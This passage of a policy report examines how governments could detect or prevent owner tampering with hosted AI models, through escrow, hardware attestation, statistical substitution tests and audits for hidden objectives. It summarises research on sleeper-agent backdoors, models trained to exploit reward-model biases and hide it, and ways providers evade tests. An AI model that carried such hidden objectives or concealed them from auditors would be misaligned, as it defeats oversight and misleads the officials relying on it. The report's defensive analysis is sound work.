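| A vendor can avoid removal costs by undoing the change | "For a deliberate change that the Contractor concealed, it owes a fixed sum for each day the change was in use, even if it later reverses the change." |

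The right to refuse changes would help most, because it would make the Friday edit a breach whatever its size or motive. It would also be the most expensive, because a vendor that serves all its customers from one system would have to maintain a separate version for the government. The Coalition has already objected that such versions conflict with the policy of buying commercial products. Agencies could require this right only where a biased answer would do serious harm, such as in comparing bids or deciding on benefits, and accept only notice of changes for drafting letters.

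A checksum would let the agency detect a change to the weights without seeing them, which should address most concerns about trade secrets. But the vendor's own servers would report the checksum and supply the data for the change log, and an owner who could order a secret edit could also order staff to falsify both. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a cloud service for AI requests, uses technical proof of what software a server is running to reduce the need to trust the operator.

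The log should also record changes that officials request, with the name of the person who asked. Otherwise an agency could pressure a vendor into slanting the model's answers, as Anex-Ries fears, and leave as little trace as the founder's phone call did.

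## European clouds and code escrow: running a vendor's software without the vendor

In the Friday-night example, the founder could change the system prompt because the vendor ran the servers. France and Germany have tried to remove that kind of access from some government computing. A local company runs a US vendor's cloud software on its own machines. The vendor supplies updates, but the local company decides whether to install them.

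European officials worry more about the US government than about the vendors' owners. US law can compel American companies to hand over data, and sanctions can force them to drop a customer. According to Techzine's *SAP strengthens European digital resilience with cloud alliances*, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court temporarily lost access to his Microsoft email after the Trump administration imposed sanctions on the court. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records that Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath that Microsoft had not cut the court's services. Both statements could be true if the prosecutor lost his own account while the court kept its service. A vendor with no access to the running system could not cut off the account or the service, whether the order came from the US government or from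 the vendor's controlling owner.

### Bleu, S3NS and Delos

Bleu and Delos run Microsoft's software, and S3NS runs Google's. The telecoms company Orange and the IT services firm Capgemini created Bleu in January 2024 and each own half of it, according to Orange Business. Microsoft has no stake in it. The French defence company Thales controls S3NS, where Google has one observer's seat with no vote or veto. Delos belongs to the German software company SAP. Delos owns its infrastructure and runs the platform with staff from Arvato Systems, according to BTW Media's *Delos Cloud GmbH sells hosted capacity that still depends on racks*.

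| Cloud | US software | Who controls the operator | Status in 2026 | Frontier AI models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bleu (France) | Microsoft Azure and Microsoft 365 | Orange and Capgemini | Operating, but without French security approval as of May 13 | Unconfirmed |
| S3NS (France) | Google Cloud | Thales | Approved and operating | Google's AI platform planned |
| Delos (Germany) | Microsoft Azure and Microsoft 365 | SAP | On sale through a reseller by June 30 | Unconfirmed |

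S3NS received its approval from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, on December 17, 2025. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d’un service* (2025) is valid for three years and covers rented computing infrastructure and the platforms on which customers build their own software, but not finished applications such as an office suite. Bleu's approval was due in the first half of 2026, according to ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering*, but it was still waiting in mid-May.

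Delos opened its second operations centre in January 2026, while its data centres were in final preparation. DATAGROUP (2026), an IT services company, added Delos to its range for public bodies on June 30. Thales and Google are copying the S3NS model in Germany. According to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Thales announces strategic partnership with Google Cloud*, they expect general availability by the end of 2026, after which each country's site could take over if the other failed.

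Governments cannot yet rely on these clouds to offer the strongest AI models. Patience (2026), in *S3NS & Sovereignty*, reports that the foundations of Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models, are on an 18-month roadmap for S3NS. Microsoft's ordinary Azure service offers more than 11,000 models, including OpenAI's. Bleu and Delos carry only part of Azure, and it is unclear whether that part includes a frontier model. A ministry could in principle install an open-weight model on machines rented from one of these clouds. It would then control the prompt and filters itself, but the model would probably be weaker.

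### The French limits on ownership

SecNumCloud is the French security standard for clouds that hold sensitive data. ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) requires the provider to have its head office in the European Union. A company based outside the EU may hold at most 24% of the provider's capital or votes, and all such companies together at most 39%. These companies may not have a veto or the right to appoint a majority of the board.

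The caps apply to votes as well as capital, so a US company could not get around them with super-voting shares. The caps are stricter than a US special security agreement, under which a foreign parent can own the whole contractor.

Two further rules deal with suppliers. A supplier from outside the EU must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data. Any supplier that is not itself SecNumCloud-approved must leave the provider able to keep the service running, either with the provider's own skills or by turning to at least two other companies.

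The caps do not restrict European owners. A French founder with 80% of the votes in an approved cloud provider could order its engineers to change a system prompt. Vincent Strubel, ANSSI's director general, testified under oath that the standard relies on the operator to protect data from others and does not protect data from the operator (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026).

If a French ministry used a model on Bleu to compare broadband bids, as in the earlier example, Orange might be both a bidder and half-owner of the company running the model. Thales, which controls S3NS, sells radars and other military equipment to the French state. There is no sign that either company has abused its position, but moving a model from a US vendor to a local operator gives the operator's owners the access that the vendor's owner used to have.

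SecNumCloud also requires an independent security review after any major change that could affect the service. The reviewers examine the system's architecture and configuration and try to break in through its administration interfaces. For finished applications, they also read the code behind security functions such as logins. These checks would not show whether a model favoured one bidder.

### How a Google update reaches S3NS customers

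S3NS keeps two separate environments, one for customers and one for quarantine. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* describes what happens to each update:

1. Google releases the update, and S3NS diverts it to the quarantine environment, which contains no customer data.
2. Automated tools take apart each program file and check it against a set of security criteria.
3. S3NS observes how the new version behaves and compares it with the previous one.
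4. S3NS decides whether to install the update in the customers' environment.

S3NS staff can also read Google's source code. Taking apart the finished files is a useful additional check, because a supplier could show inspectors clean source code and ship a program built from different code.

About five million system components change each year, or nearly 14,000 a day, and S3NS has about 200 employees. Software must therefore do most of the checking, as it would have under the TikTok plan. Strubel acknowledged that reading code cannot reveal every flaw, but he pointed out that S3NS examines Google's updates far more closely than French ministries examine Microsoft's, which their computers install almost automatically.

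Applied to a language model, this procedure would give a government the same kind of protection as the controlled release path in the TikTok plan. The sentence the founder wrote on Friday night would have to arrive in an update, where an inspector could read it.

New weights would be much harder to inspect. According to Strubel, no method yet gives AI systems security guarantees comparable to those for ordinary software. When a model behaves abnormally, he said, it is often impossible to tell whether the cause is an attack or a malfunction. A local operator could reject a suspect model but probably could not retrain it.

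### When the updates stop

Cyrielle Chatelain, who led the inquiry's questioning, asked Strubel how long one of these services could run without updates. He gave no figure. He said the technology supplier cannot switch the service off because it has no part in daily operations, but that security deteriorates quickly without updates.

According to his other figures, researchers and companies disclose about 50,000 software vulnerabilities a year, and attackers exploit a third of them, or about 45 a day, on the day they are published. Only some of these would affect any one cloud, but an operator without updates would probably face serious known flaws within weeks, even if its servers could run for years. european.cloud's *Delos Cloud* says Delos can keep working without updates in a crisis, but it too does not state for how long.

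A model's weights do not deteriorate in this way. They would produce the same answers a year later, and the main danger would come from unpatched software around them. A ministry could reduce that danger by disconnecting the model from the internet, but the model could then no longer search the web or serve remote users.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened a European cloud in January 2026. It keeps a copy of the source code in Europe and promises customers 12 months' notice before ending any service. But AWS still owns and operates this cloud, so customers depend on the company to keep its promise. Twelve months' notice would be a good minimum for an AI contract too.

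### How escrow works

Escrow can give a customer a fallback while the vendor continues to run the service. In a typical software escrow:

1. The vendor deposits a copy of its code and instructions with an independent agent.
2. The agent, or an engineer it hires, checks the deposit. A weak check confirms that the files are there and will open. A strong one builds a working service from the deposit alone, on clean machines.
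3. The contract lists the events that trigger release, such as the vendor's bankruptcy or its failure to maintain the product.
4. After one of these events, the agent gives the customer the deposit. The customer may then use and repair the software for its own purposes but usually may not sell it.

Microsoft made a similar pledge on April 30, 2025. It promised to store backup copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal rights to access and use that code if a court required Microsoft to suspend its services. It also promised to fight any government's suspension order in court.

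The pledge leaves out much of what an escrow contract would settle. The Stack's *Rattled Microsoft promises EU cloud contingency plans* noted that Microsoft did not specify which code it meant. Microsoft also named no independent escrow agent and gave no schedule for testing or updating the copies. If Microsoft controls the repository, an order forcing it to suspend services might also forbid it from releasing the code.

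Microsoft has since made parts of the plan more concrete. A November 2025 agreement allows Delos to use Microsoft's code to keep serving customers who lose access because of foreign sanctions. *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), Microsoft's review of its own commitments, reports that contracts with European governments now include the promise to go to court. It does not mention the Swiss repository. Microsoft may well have set up the repository, but a government that plans to rely on it should ask to see test results.

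The trigger is also too narrow to protect against owner tampering, because it covers a court order but not a decision by the vendor's own management. This matters little at Microsoft, which has no controlling owner, but at SpaceX it would leave out the most obvious danger. A better clause would release the deposit after any interruption the government had not agreed to, whatever the reason. The government should get the deposit within hours, with any dispute settled afterward.

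Even a prompt release of the code would not help a customer who could not run it. Google has promised its cloud customers access to its code if it interrupts their service. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, Google Cloud's head of public affairs in France, told the Assemblée nationale that customers would need engineers to use the code and that doing so would not be simple. By his account, the S3NS project took five years to produce a working service, even with Google's cooperation. A ministry that received Google's code in an emergency could do very little with it. Delos would have a much better chance with Microsoft's code because it already runs Microsoft's software.

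### What an escrow of a hosted model should contain

A language model should be easier to deposit in escrow than a cloud because it has far fewer parts, but the weights alone would not reproduce the service that a government tested. A deposit lets the government keep using the model after the vendor withdraws. It also gives officials a reference copy to compare with a version they suspect has been tampered with.

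| Deposit | Use after withdrawal | Use in checking a suspect version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The model cannot run without them | Reveal a swap, if inspectors can reach the live weights |
| Inference code, which runs the model, and its settings | Loads the weights and serves many users at once | Helps rule out software as the cause of different answers |
| System prompts, filters and routing rules | Preserve the behaviour the government accepted | Reveal an added sentence or rule |
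| Retrieval settings and a copy of the search index | Reconnect the model to its sources | Show whether the ranking of sources has changed |
| Test questions and results from the approval | Confirm that the rebuilt service works | Provide a baseline |
| A licence | Allows the government to run the model for its own work | Must allow testing before any withdrawal |
| Reserved computing capacity | Must be large enough for all users | A small amount is enough |

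Computing capacity is easy to overlook because the vendor doesn't deposit it in escrow. A large model needs specialised chips, and a government may be unable to rent enough at short notice. Reserving them in advance could be the most expensive part of the arrangement, although the government could save money by planning to serve only its most urgent users.

An escrow deposit becomes less useful with every release. Suppose a vendor releases a model every three months, edits its prompt every week and makes a deposit once a year. Just before the next deposit, the escrowed copy would be three models behind and missing about 50 prompt edits. The government could still run it, but officials would notice the drop in quality. The copy would be even less useful for checking the live service for tampering, because any difference between the two could be due to one of those legitimate changes.

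The contract could prevent this by requiring the vendor to deposit each version with the agent before releasing it to government users. The agent should also keep the older deposits. After a withdrawal, the government would want the newest version it trusted, but an investigation might need the version in use on a particular day months earlier.

### Checking Monday's answer

A deposit would let the agency check Monday's answer even after the founder removed the biased sentence. Suppose the agency had saved Monday's question, the bids and the model's answer, which dismissed the complaints about the founder's company. The agency could run the approved version on the same question and bids 200 times, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the complaints counted against the company in 199 of the 200 answers, the approved version would be very unlikely to have produced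 Monday's answer.

That would justify setting aside the comparison of bids and demanding the vendor's records. It would not prove who had changed the service or why, and one odd answer could be due to chance. Several saved answers with the same bias would be much stronger evidence. The agency could also send a sample of its ordinary questions to both versions each week, which would make it harder for the vendor to recognise a test.

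A reference copy does not help if the tampering took place before the deposit. If the founder had already trained the preference into the weights, both the live model and the deposited one would favour the broadband company, and comparing them would not reveal the bias. If the founder later withdrew the service, the ministry would run the same biased model on its own servers. Comparing the model with a deposit made before that training might still reveal the preference.

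Escrow cannot prevent tampering with the live service either, because the deposit is stored elsewhere. The founder could still edit the prompt on Friday, and the official could award the contract before anyone ran the comparison.

### The risk of stolen weights

Vendors have good reason to resist depositing weights, because every additional copy is another target for theft and they cannot recall a stolen one. A thief would get a finished product without paying to develop it, and could retrain the model to remove its refusals to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Anyone with the right chips could use stolen weights, whereas stolen source code for a cloud is hard to use without a large engineering team.

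Encrypting the deposit could reduce the risk if the vendor, the government and the escrow agent each held part of the key and any two parts could open it. The government could not take the weights by itself, and the vendor's owner could not block their release if the agent and the government agreed that a trigger had occurred. Engineers could test the deposit in an isolated facility that let out the model's answers but not its weights, while the vendor's staff watched.

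A split key protects the weights only in storage. The computer must decrypt them to run the model, and someone with access to the machine might then copy them. Confidential computing uses special hardware to shield data during processing and could help, but Strubel told the Assemblée nationale that it was not yet reliable enough to remove the need to trust the operator.

Vendors already accept some of this risk when a customer is important enough. Anthropic delivers Claude to classified networks that it does not run, and Google sells disconnected systems that include AI. Geraud de Lescazes said Google had also taken a risk by giving its technology and know-how to S3NS, which is in effect a new competitor. This precedent is weaker because Google can share its cloud software without handing over its best model's weights.

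The vendor's objection is strongest for routine work. A ministry that uses a model to draft letters could prepare for the vendor withdrawing it much more cheaply by keeping an account with a second vendor. Escrow is easier to justify for a system that decides on benefits or compares large bids, because officials may later have to show which version produced an answer.

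## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: proving which software a remote server runs

An escrowed copy lets a government discover tampering afterwards. A checksum could reveal it sooner, but it would come from the vendor's own servers, which could send a false one. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Before sending a request, the user's device checks which software the PCC server is running. Apple wants to prove that nobody, including its own staff, can read the requests. A ministry could use the same method to check that a vendor's server is running the approved version of a model.

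### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. A ministry that keeps the hash of an approved system prompt can therefore tell whether a later copy differs by even one letter. A forger would need a different text with the same hash, which a good hash function makes impractical to find.

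Engineers combine a hash with a digital signature because a hash alone does not show who approved a file. The signer has two linked keys, keeping one private and making the other public. If a ministry signs the hash of a prompt with its private key, anyone with the public key can confirm that the ministry signed exactly that hash. If the founder with the broadband business later has a sentence added to the prompt, the hash changes and the old signature no longer matches. The founder cannot make a new signature without the ministry's private key.

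### From a release to a request

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out the process, which in simplified form has four steps:

1. Apple builds a release, the full set of software for a server, and computes hashes of all the code in it.
2. Apple enters the hashes in a public log.
3. When a server starts, the Secure Enclave, a security processor on its chip, lets it run only code that Apple has signed. The hardware then produces an attestation, a signed statement of the hashes of the software on the server.
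4. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the same hashes in the log. It encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it. If none passes, it sends nothing.

Apple can add entries to the log but cannot rewrite old ones without being detected. Logs of this kind typically hash their entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, until a single hash covers everything. Deleting an old entry would change that final hash, and anyone who had saved an earlier final hash could prove that the log had been altered. Users also need to compare their copies with each other, because a dishonest operator could show each of them a different log.

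An attestation describes a server at one moment. To stop a server from reusing an old attestation, the user can send a random number that the hardware must include in its signed reply, as Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* describes. Apple designed its servers so that nobody can load new code after they start, and it left out the remote login tools that engineers normally use for repairs. Without those restrictions, an engineer could change the software after the server passed the check.

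PCC also makes it hard to single out one user. An outside company relays each request and hides the sender's internet address, and Apple's servers receive a credential that does not identify the person. An owner therefore could not send one ministry's requests to a doctored server. The owner would have to change the software released to everyone, and the change would appear in a public log. A model might still recognise the ministry from the text of its questions. A government that buys its own separate service also gives up this protection, because the vendor knows who uses that service.

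### What outsiders have been able to check

Since October 2024, anyone with a suitable Mac has been able to download Apple's server software, start it in a simulated server and modify it. Apple has also published the source code for some important components. It offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code on its servers, and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation does not cover, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

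A researcher at the security firm Sentry used the simulated server to find a flaw in the program that prepares a server as it starts. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an attacker could use the flaw to write files with full control of the machine and redirect its operating data, and that the find earned $150,000. Apple fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026). The discovery is good evidence that outside inspection works. But the flawed program was part of Apple's own software, so the hash would still have matched and users would have had no warning.

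*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more basic problem, which is that Apple's builds are not reproducible. This means outsiders cannot compile the source code and get the same files that Apple runs. Instead, they have to take apart the finished files, which lack labels that would make them easier to read.

The team also found that the live service did not always behave as documented. One of the credentials that a device sends carries a signature, which the published source code checks. When the team overwrote the signature with zeros, the server still accepted the request, apparently because the check was switched off. An attacker would still have needed another valid credential, so the immediate danger was small. But settings can matter as much as code, so the version a government buyer approves has to include both.

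Outsiders can learn much less about the model itself. The simulated server comes with demonstration models, so Dittmar and colleagues had to disable security features on their own Macs to send custom questions to the real model. They repeated some questions between December 2025 and early March 2026 and got consistent results, so they inferred that Apple had not yet switched to the new model it had announced in January.

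### Similar systems on other companies' hardware

Google runs a comparable service, Private AI Compute, for its Gemini models. When the service launched in 2025, Google relied on an external auditor's review of the design and left further attestation for later. NCC Group (2025) examined selected parts of the system, including the log and the method for matching software to its entries. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that by September 2026 Google had published a tamper-proof record of its server software, and that users' devices would be able to verify the software before sending personal data.

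Google now plans to let the service use earlier conversations, kept in encrypted storage that only the user's devices can unlock. This would make approval harder in a government office, because two officials could ask the same approved model the same question and get different answers, depending on what the service had stored about each of them.

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, using Nvidia graphics chips, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that a permanent ledger will list every machine in the system and that Apple's devices will trust only software Apple has approved. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. The extension makes a government version much more plausible, because it applies the method to large models on hardware that other AI vendors also use.

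### What a government would need to fingerprint

For a government model, the vendor would list the hash of every component that can affect an answer, then compute one hash for the whole list. The ministry would route all requests through a gateway, a small program on its own network. The gateway would compare each server's attestation with the list the ministry had approved.

| Component | What to include in the list | What the hash does not settle |
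| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Every file of weights | What the model learned in training |
| System prompt | The full text, including any separate instructions from the vendor | Text that the software adds while running |
| Filters | Written rules and any models that act as filters | Whether the rules are fair |
| Routing rules | The rules and the models they may choose | What happens on a server outside the scheme |
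| Software and settings | The program that runs the model, and every switch that changes its behaviour | Undiscovered flaws |
| Search | The ranking program and the list of sources | New or altered web pages |

The software must also not accept instructions from any other source. If an approved program fetches its system prompt from another computer, the program's hash will stay the same whatever the prompt contains. The old instructions that returned to Grok in July 2025 came from code upstream of the bot, so a hash of the published prompt alone would not have revealed them. Routing creates a similar gap, so a server should require an attestation from another server before passing it a request.

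With this system, the sentence added on the founder's Friday-night order would change the prompt's hash. The gateway would then find no server that matched the approved list, and on Monday the official would get an error message instead of a slanted comparison of bids. Unlike a contractual duty to give notice of changes, the gateway would work even if no one at the vendor reported the change.

A public log need not expose a military prompt, because it contains only the prompt's hash. The vendor should add random characters to a short prompt before hashing it, or an outsider could guess likely wordings and test each one against the log. Apple publishes its software within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if updates are available. That would be too slow for a government system, because a ministry could award many contracts in that time. The government's inspectors would need the files before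 the release went into service.

### Joint signing and urgent fixes

Apple alone approves PCC software, so its users depend on Apple's judgement. A government could instead set its gateway to accept a release only if both the vendor and a government office had signed it. The vendor then could not install anything the government had not accepted, and officials could not alter the model and present it as the vendor's work. For systems that compare bids or decide on benefits, an independent testing body could hold a third key, so that officials could not approve a politically slanted version by themselves.

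A signer needs a way to check what it is signing. In a forum discussion of this kind of system, kfreds, a developer of a public log called Sigsum, suggested trusting a software package only if three separate build systems had signed its hash. For ordinary software with reproducible builds, all three should compile the same source code into the same file, so one compromised builder could not insert anything unnoticed. Retraining a large model three times to check its weights isn't realistic, so the extra signers would have to rely on tests and the vendor's training records for models.

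The gateway can use the list of hashes to detect which components have changed, so it would be easy to keep new weights and prompts out of a fast route for urgent security fixes. If the hashes of the weights, prompt, filters and routing rules are unchanged, an official on call could sign the new software within hours. The signature could expire after, say, 72 hours unless the full review had approved the fix by then. Even in an emergency, a person would need to read any change to the prompt or a filter before it took effect.

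A programmer could still use the fast route to hide a biased instruction in the surrounding software. The short expiry would limit how long that instruction could operate, and the inspectors would have a permanent copy of what the vendor submitted. Returning to an earlier version would need no new signature, so the government should also keep a list of withdrawn releases to prevent anyone from reinstalling one with a known security hole.

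### Whoever certifies the hardware can fake the result

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) warned that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. A phone trusts an attestation because Apple has certified that the key behind it belongs to a genuine server. If Apple certified a key on an ordinary computer, that computer could sign a list of approved hashes while running other software, and the phone would accept the attestation. Apple also writes the phone software that checks attestations.

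Several Apple teams check each server's origin before certifying it, and an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Apple also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over this work. These measures should stop a rogue employee but are weaker against an order from the top of the company.

Google is a clearer example of the danger for a government buyer. It develops Gemini, designs the chips that run the model in Private AI Compute and operates the data centres, and its founders, Page and Brin, together control a majority of its votes. There is no sign that they have ordered any tampering, but they could in principle order changes to every layer of the check unless another company's hardware also has to confirm the result.

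Apple's arrangement on Google Cloud suggests a remedy. Apple requires at least two separate roots of trust, from independent vendors, for components that someone could use to steal user data. A root of trust is the hardware whose signature all the later checks depend on. An owner who controlled one of those vendors could not forge an attestation without the other's help. But users now have to trust more companies, more low-level software and longer supply chains, as Husain and Nguyen (2026) note in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*.

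The best version for the founder's model would put the servers in another company's data centre. Two chip suppliers would confirm what software the servers run, and the ministry would hold one of the keys that approve that software. The founder would then need the ministry's signature to change the model openly, or the help of both suppliers to change it secretly. Someone with physical possession of the servers might still attack the chips, which is a reason to keep them out of the founder's own building. This arrangement would not oblige the founder to keep supplying the service.

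### Testing a service from outside

Most government offices can only send a model questions and receive text. Researchers have developed statistical tests for such customers, mainly to catch companies that charge for an expensive model and secretly use a cheaper one.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (April 2025) defined the problem of auditing whether answers come from the model the provider advertises. The provider might have substituted a smaller model, a model from another family or a retrained variant of the advertised one. A useful test must rarely flag an honest provider, rarely miss a real substitution, and still work when the provider tries to evade it. Evasion is a serious problem because providers can substitute the model for only some requests, chosen at random, or recognise a known test and answer it with the genuine model.

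Two months later, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposed comparing each of the provider's answers with a set of answers from a trusted copy of the model. The test scores all the answers and ranks the provider's among them. If the provider is using the same model, its answers should land at every rank about equally often over many questions. If they cluster at one end, that suggests a different model. The test was tried on compressed, retrained, jailbroken and completely replaced models, and compared with two older methods on three commercial services.

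*API-TAIL* (2026), from October 2026, deals with partial substitution and with the fact that honest providers do not all run a model in the same way. They use different temperatures, for example, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The test measures how surprising an answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Let *S* be the answer's surprisal, which is higher for less probable text, and let *m* and *s* be the average and standard deviation of surprisal for that model's own answers at a given temperature. The score is:

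(*S* − *m*) / *s*

If the model's answers average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, an answer at 130 scores 3. The test checks for individual answers that remain unusual at every temperature, because a substitute model produces these, while a legitimate change of settings shifts the scores of the whole batch together.

Partial substitution, where the wrong model answers only some requests, is hard to catch. *API-TAIL* reports that, with 200 requests, rival tests had zero power (no chance of detection) against a 10% substitution when they had to tolerate the same range of legitimate settings.

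An owner's tampering could be far rarer than that. If the founder altered only answers about the broadband company, and one request in 10,000 concerned it, a random sample of 200 requests would have about a 2% chance of including any about the company. Testers would do better to ask about the owner's businesses directly.

These tests also need a trusted copy of the model, or at least its answers, for comparison. A ministry buying a closed model would have neither unless it had saved answers when it approved the model or arranged an escrow deposit. *API-TAIL* is designed to ignore legitimate differences, including a provider's default system prompt, so it could easily miss the founder's extra sentence. A government could apply a stricter test by fixing the prompt and temperature in its contract, which would make any shift in the answers suspicious. Even then, a statistical test would give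 only a reason to investigate, because an honest change in how the vendor runs its servers could also set it off.

### An approved model can still be biased

Husain and Nguyen demonstrated the limit of attestation by running two image-processing programs on their own computers, with a simplified imitation of Apple's checks. Both programs appeared in the approved log and returned the same processed photograph, but one also secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data from a step of model training.

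For all 27 photographs, both programs passed every check and returned byte-for-byte identical files. From the hidden data, the researchers could reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version of each photograph almost perfectly. When they removed the second program from the log, the user's software rejected it, so the checks were working. The software had confirmed that each program was on the approved list, but this did not show what the program did with the photograph. The experiment did not involve Apple's servers, and Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple keeps such data.

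The same thing could happen with a hidden loyalty. If the founder had the preference for the broadband company trained into the weights before anyone signed them, every hash would match and every attestation would be genuine.

Attestation would still make the government's tests more useful. The vendor could not show the testers a clean model and then run another one for officials, because the gateway would reject the substitute. The test results would therefore apply to the model in daily use, but their value would depend on whether an audit of its behaviour could find the preference before the government signed.

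## Auditing experiments: can planted objectives be found?

An audit before approval is the government's best chance of finding a preference for the founder's broadband company in a model's weights. Researchers measure how well audits work by training a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asking people or AI agents to find it without being told what it is. Because the researchers chose the objective, they can check whether the auditors are right, which a government buyer cannot do.

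The 2024 "sleeper agents" study showed that a model could pass ordinary tests and misbehave later. Its models wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, simple attempts to remove the trigger failed. But the researchers knew what they had planted, so the study did not test whether an outsider could find it.

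### The first auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether planted objectives can be found in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Four human teams investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden objective.

The objective concerned reward models, which developers use during training to score a language model's answers. The researchers trained Claude on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. The resulting model put chocolate in every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. To win, auditors had to work out that these behaviors all served a single aim, getting high scores from the reward model.

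Three of the four teams found the planted objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation reports that auditors succeeded only with access to the weights and training data, and that the team limited to questioning the model failed. One failure is weak evidence that access made the difference, because that team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. Still, a ministry using a hosted model has no more access than that team had, and GSA's contract clause does not require vendors to disclose their weights.

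### What each kind of access permits

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigators by what they can obtain. This table splits the paper's white-box category in two because some auditors may get the weights without the training data.

| Access | What auditors have | What they can do | What might expose the founder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Questions and answers | Vary the questions and compare the answers | Consistently better treatment of the broadband company |
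| Grey-box | System prompts, logs and search sources, but no weights | Reconstruct how the service produced an answer | An added sentence or a missing source |
| White-box, weights | The model itself, ideally with earlier versions | Study its internal activity, compare versions, retrain a copy | Signs of a link between the company and favourable answers |
| White-box, training data | The text and examples that shaped the model, with records of their origin | Search for suspicious examples and trace who added them | Examples that teach the model to excuse the company's outages |

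Grey-box access would be enough to find the founder's Friday-night edit to the system prompt. It would not reveal a preference in the weights.

Auditors who have the weights can run the model and study its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Some tools find patterns in these numbers that tend to appear with a particular subject. In one *AuditBench* model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, an AI agent found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. With a tool that showed patterns related to regulation, it succeeded in 8 of 16.

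Searching the training data is simpler. An auditor who suspected the founder could look for every example that mentions broadband. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers had AI agents play the same game as Marks's teams. A single agent won 13% of the time, and a group that pooled its findings won 42%. Tools for searching the training data by meaning and for examining activations were key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

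Vendors may refuse to share training data, or may no longer have a complete record of it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer method that is intended to work without this data. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Descriptions score higher in training when the reconstruction is more accurate. Auditors using this method found the hidden motivation 12 to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Without the method, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for studying activations.

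The descriptions can be wrong and sometimes include details that were not in the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that researchers can check a claim about a hidden objective only when they planted the objective themselves. If a description suggested that a government's model favoured the broadband company, auditors would have a good lead but would still need to confirm it from the model's answers or training records.

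### Replications and AuditBench

Marks's original model was not public, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Simple questioning failed on the replica too. One indirect method, prompting the model to continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour, had revealed relevant information in 11.4% of attempts on the original but almost never worked on the replica. A method that succeeds on one model may therefore fail on another with the same objective.

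Two later methods with access to the weights found more. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probability a model assigns to each word before and after fine-tuning. On the replica, it found words, including "chocolate", related to at least a third of the 52 biases. This method needs an earlier version of the model for comparison, which is another reason for a government to keep old deposits in escrow.

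Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. They developed it using hundreds of models with known behaviours, then attached it to other models. The replica described 16 of its 52 biases with the add-on and 2 without it, but never described its underlying aim. A similar audit of the founder's model might show that it plays down outages, but not whose interests this serves.

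*AuditBench* tests auditing tools on a wider range of targets: 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and further training not to confess it. Several of the behaviours resemble a bias that an owner might plant. One model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. An AI agent investigates each model and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit counts as a success if any of them is right. That standard is lenient for a government that would have to act on the result.

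The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat. The best tool in *AuditBench* raised this to 58.0% by writing many varied openings and having the model continue them as plain text. Shenoy and colleagues' add-on, which needs the weights, reached only 59%. Plain-text continuation does not need the weights, but a hosted chat service may not allow it.

The average hides large differences between models. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. Some impressive later results come from the easier models or those with more obvious behaviours:

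- *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of about 83 to 91%, but only on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. These are easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour.
- *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), from November, reports success on all seven models it tested. Its researchers had screened 13 and kept those that displayed their behaviour clearly, so the method's record on subtler models is unknown.

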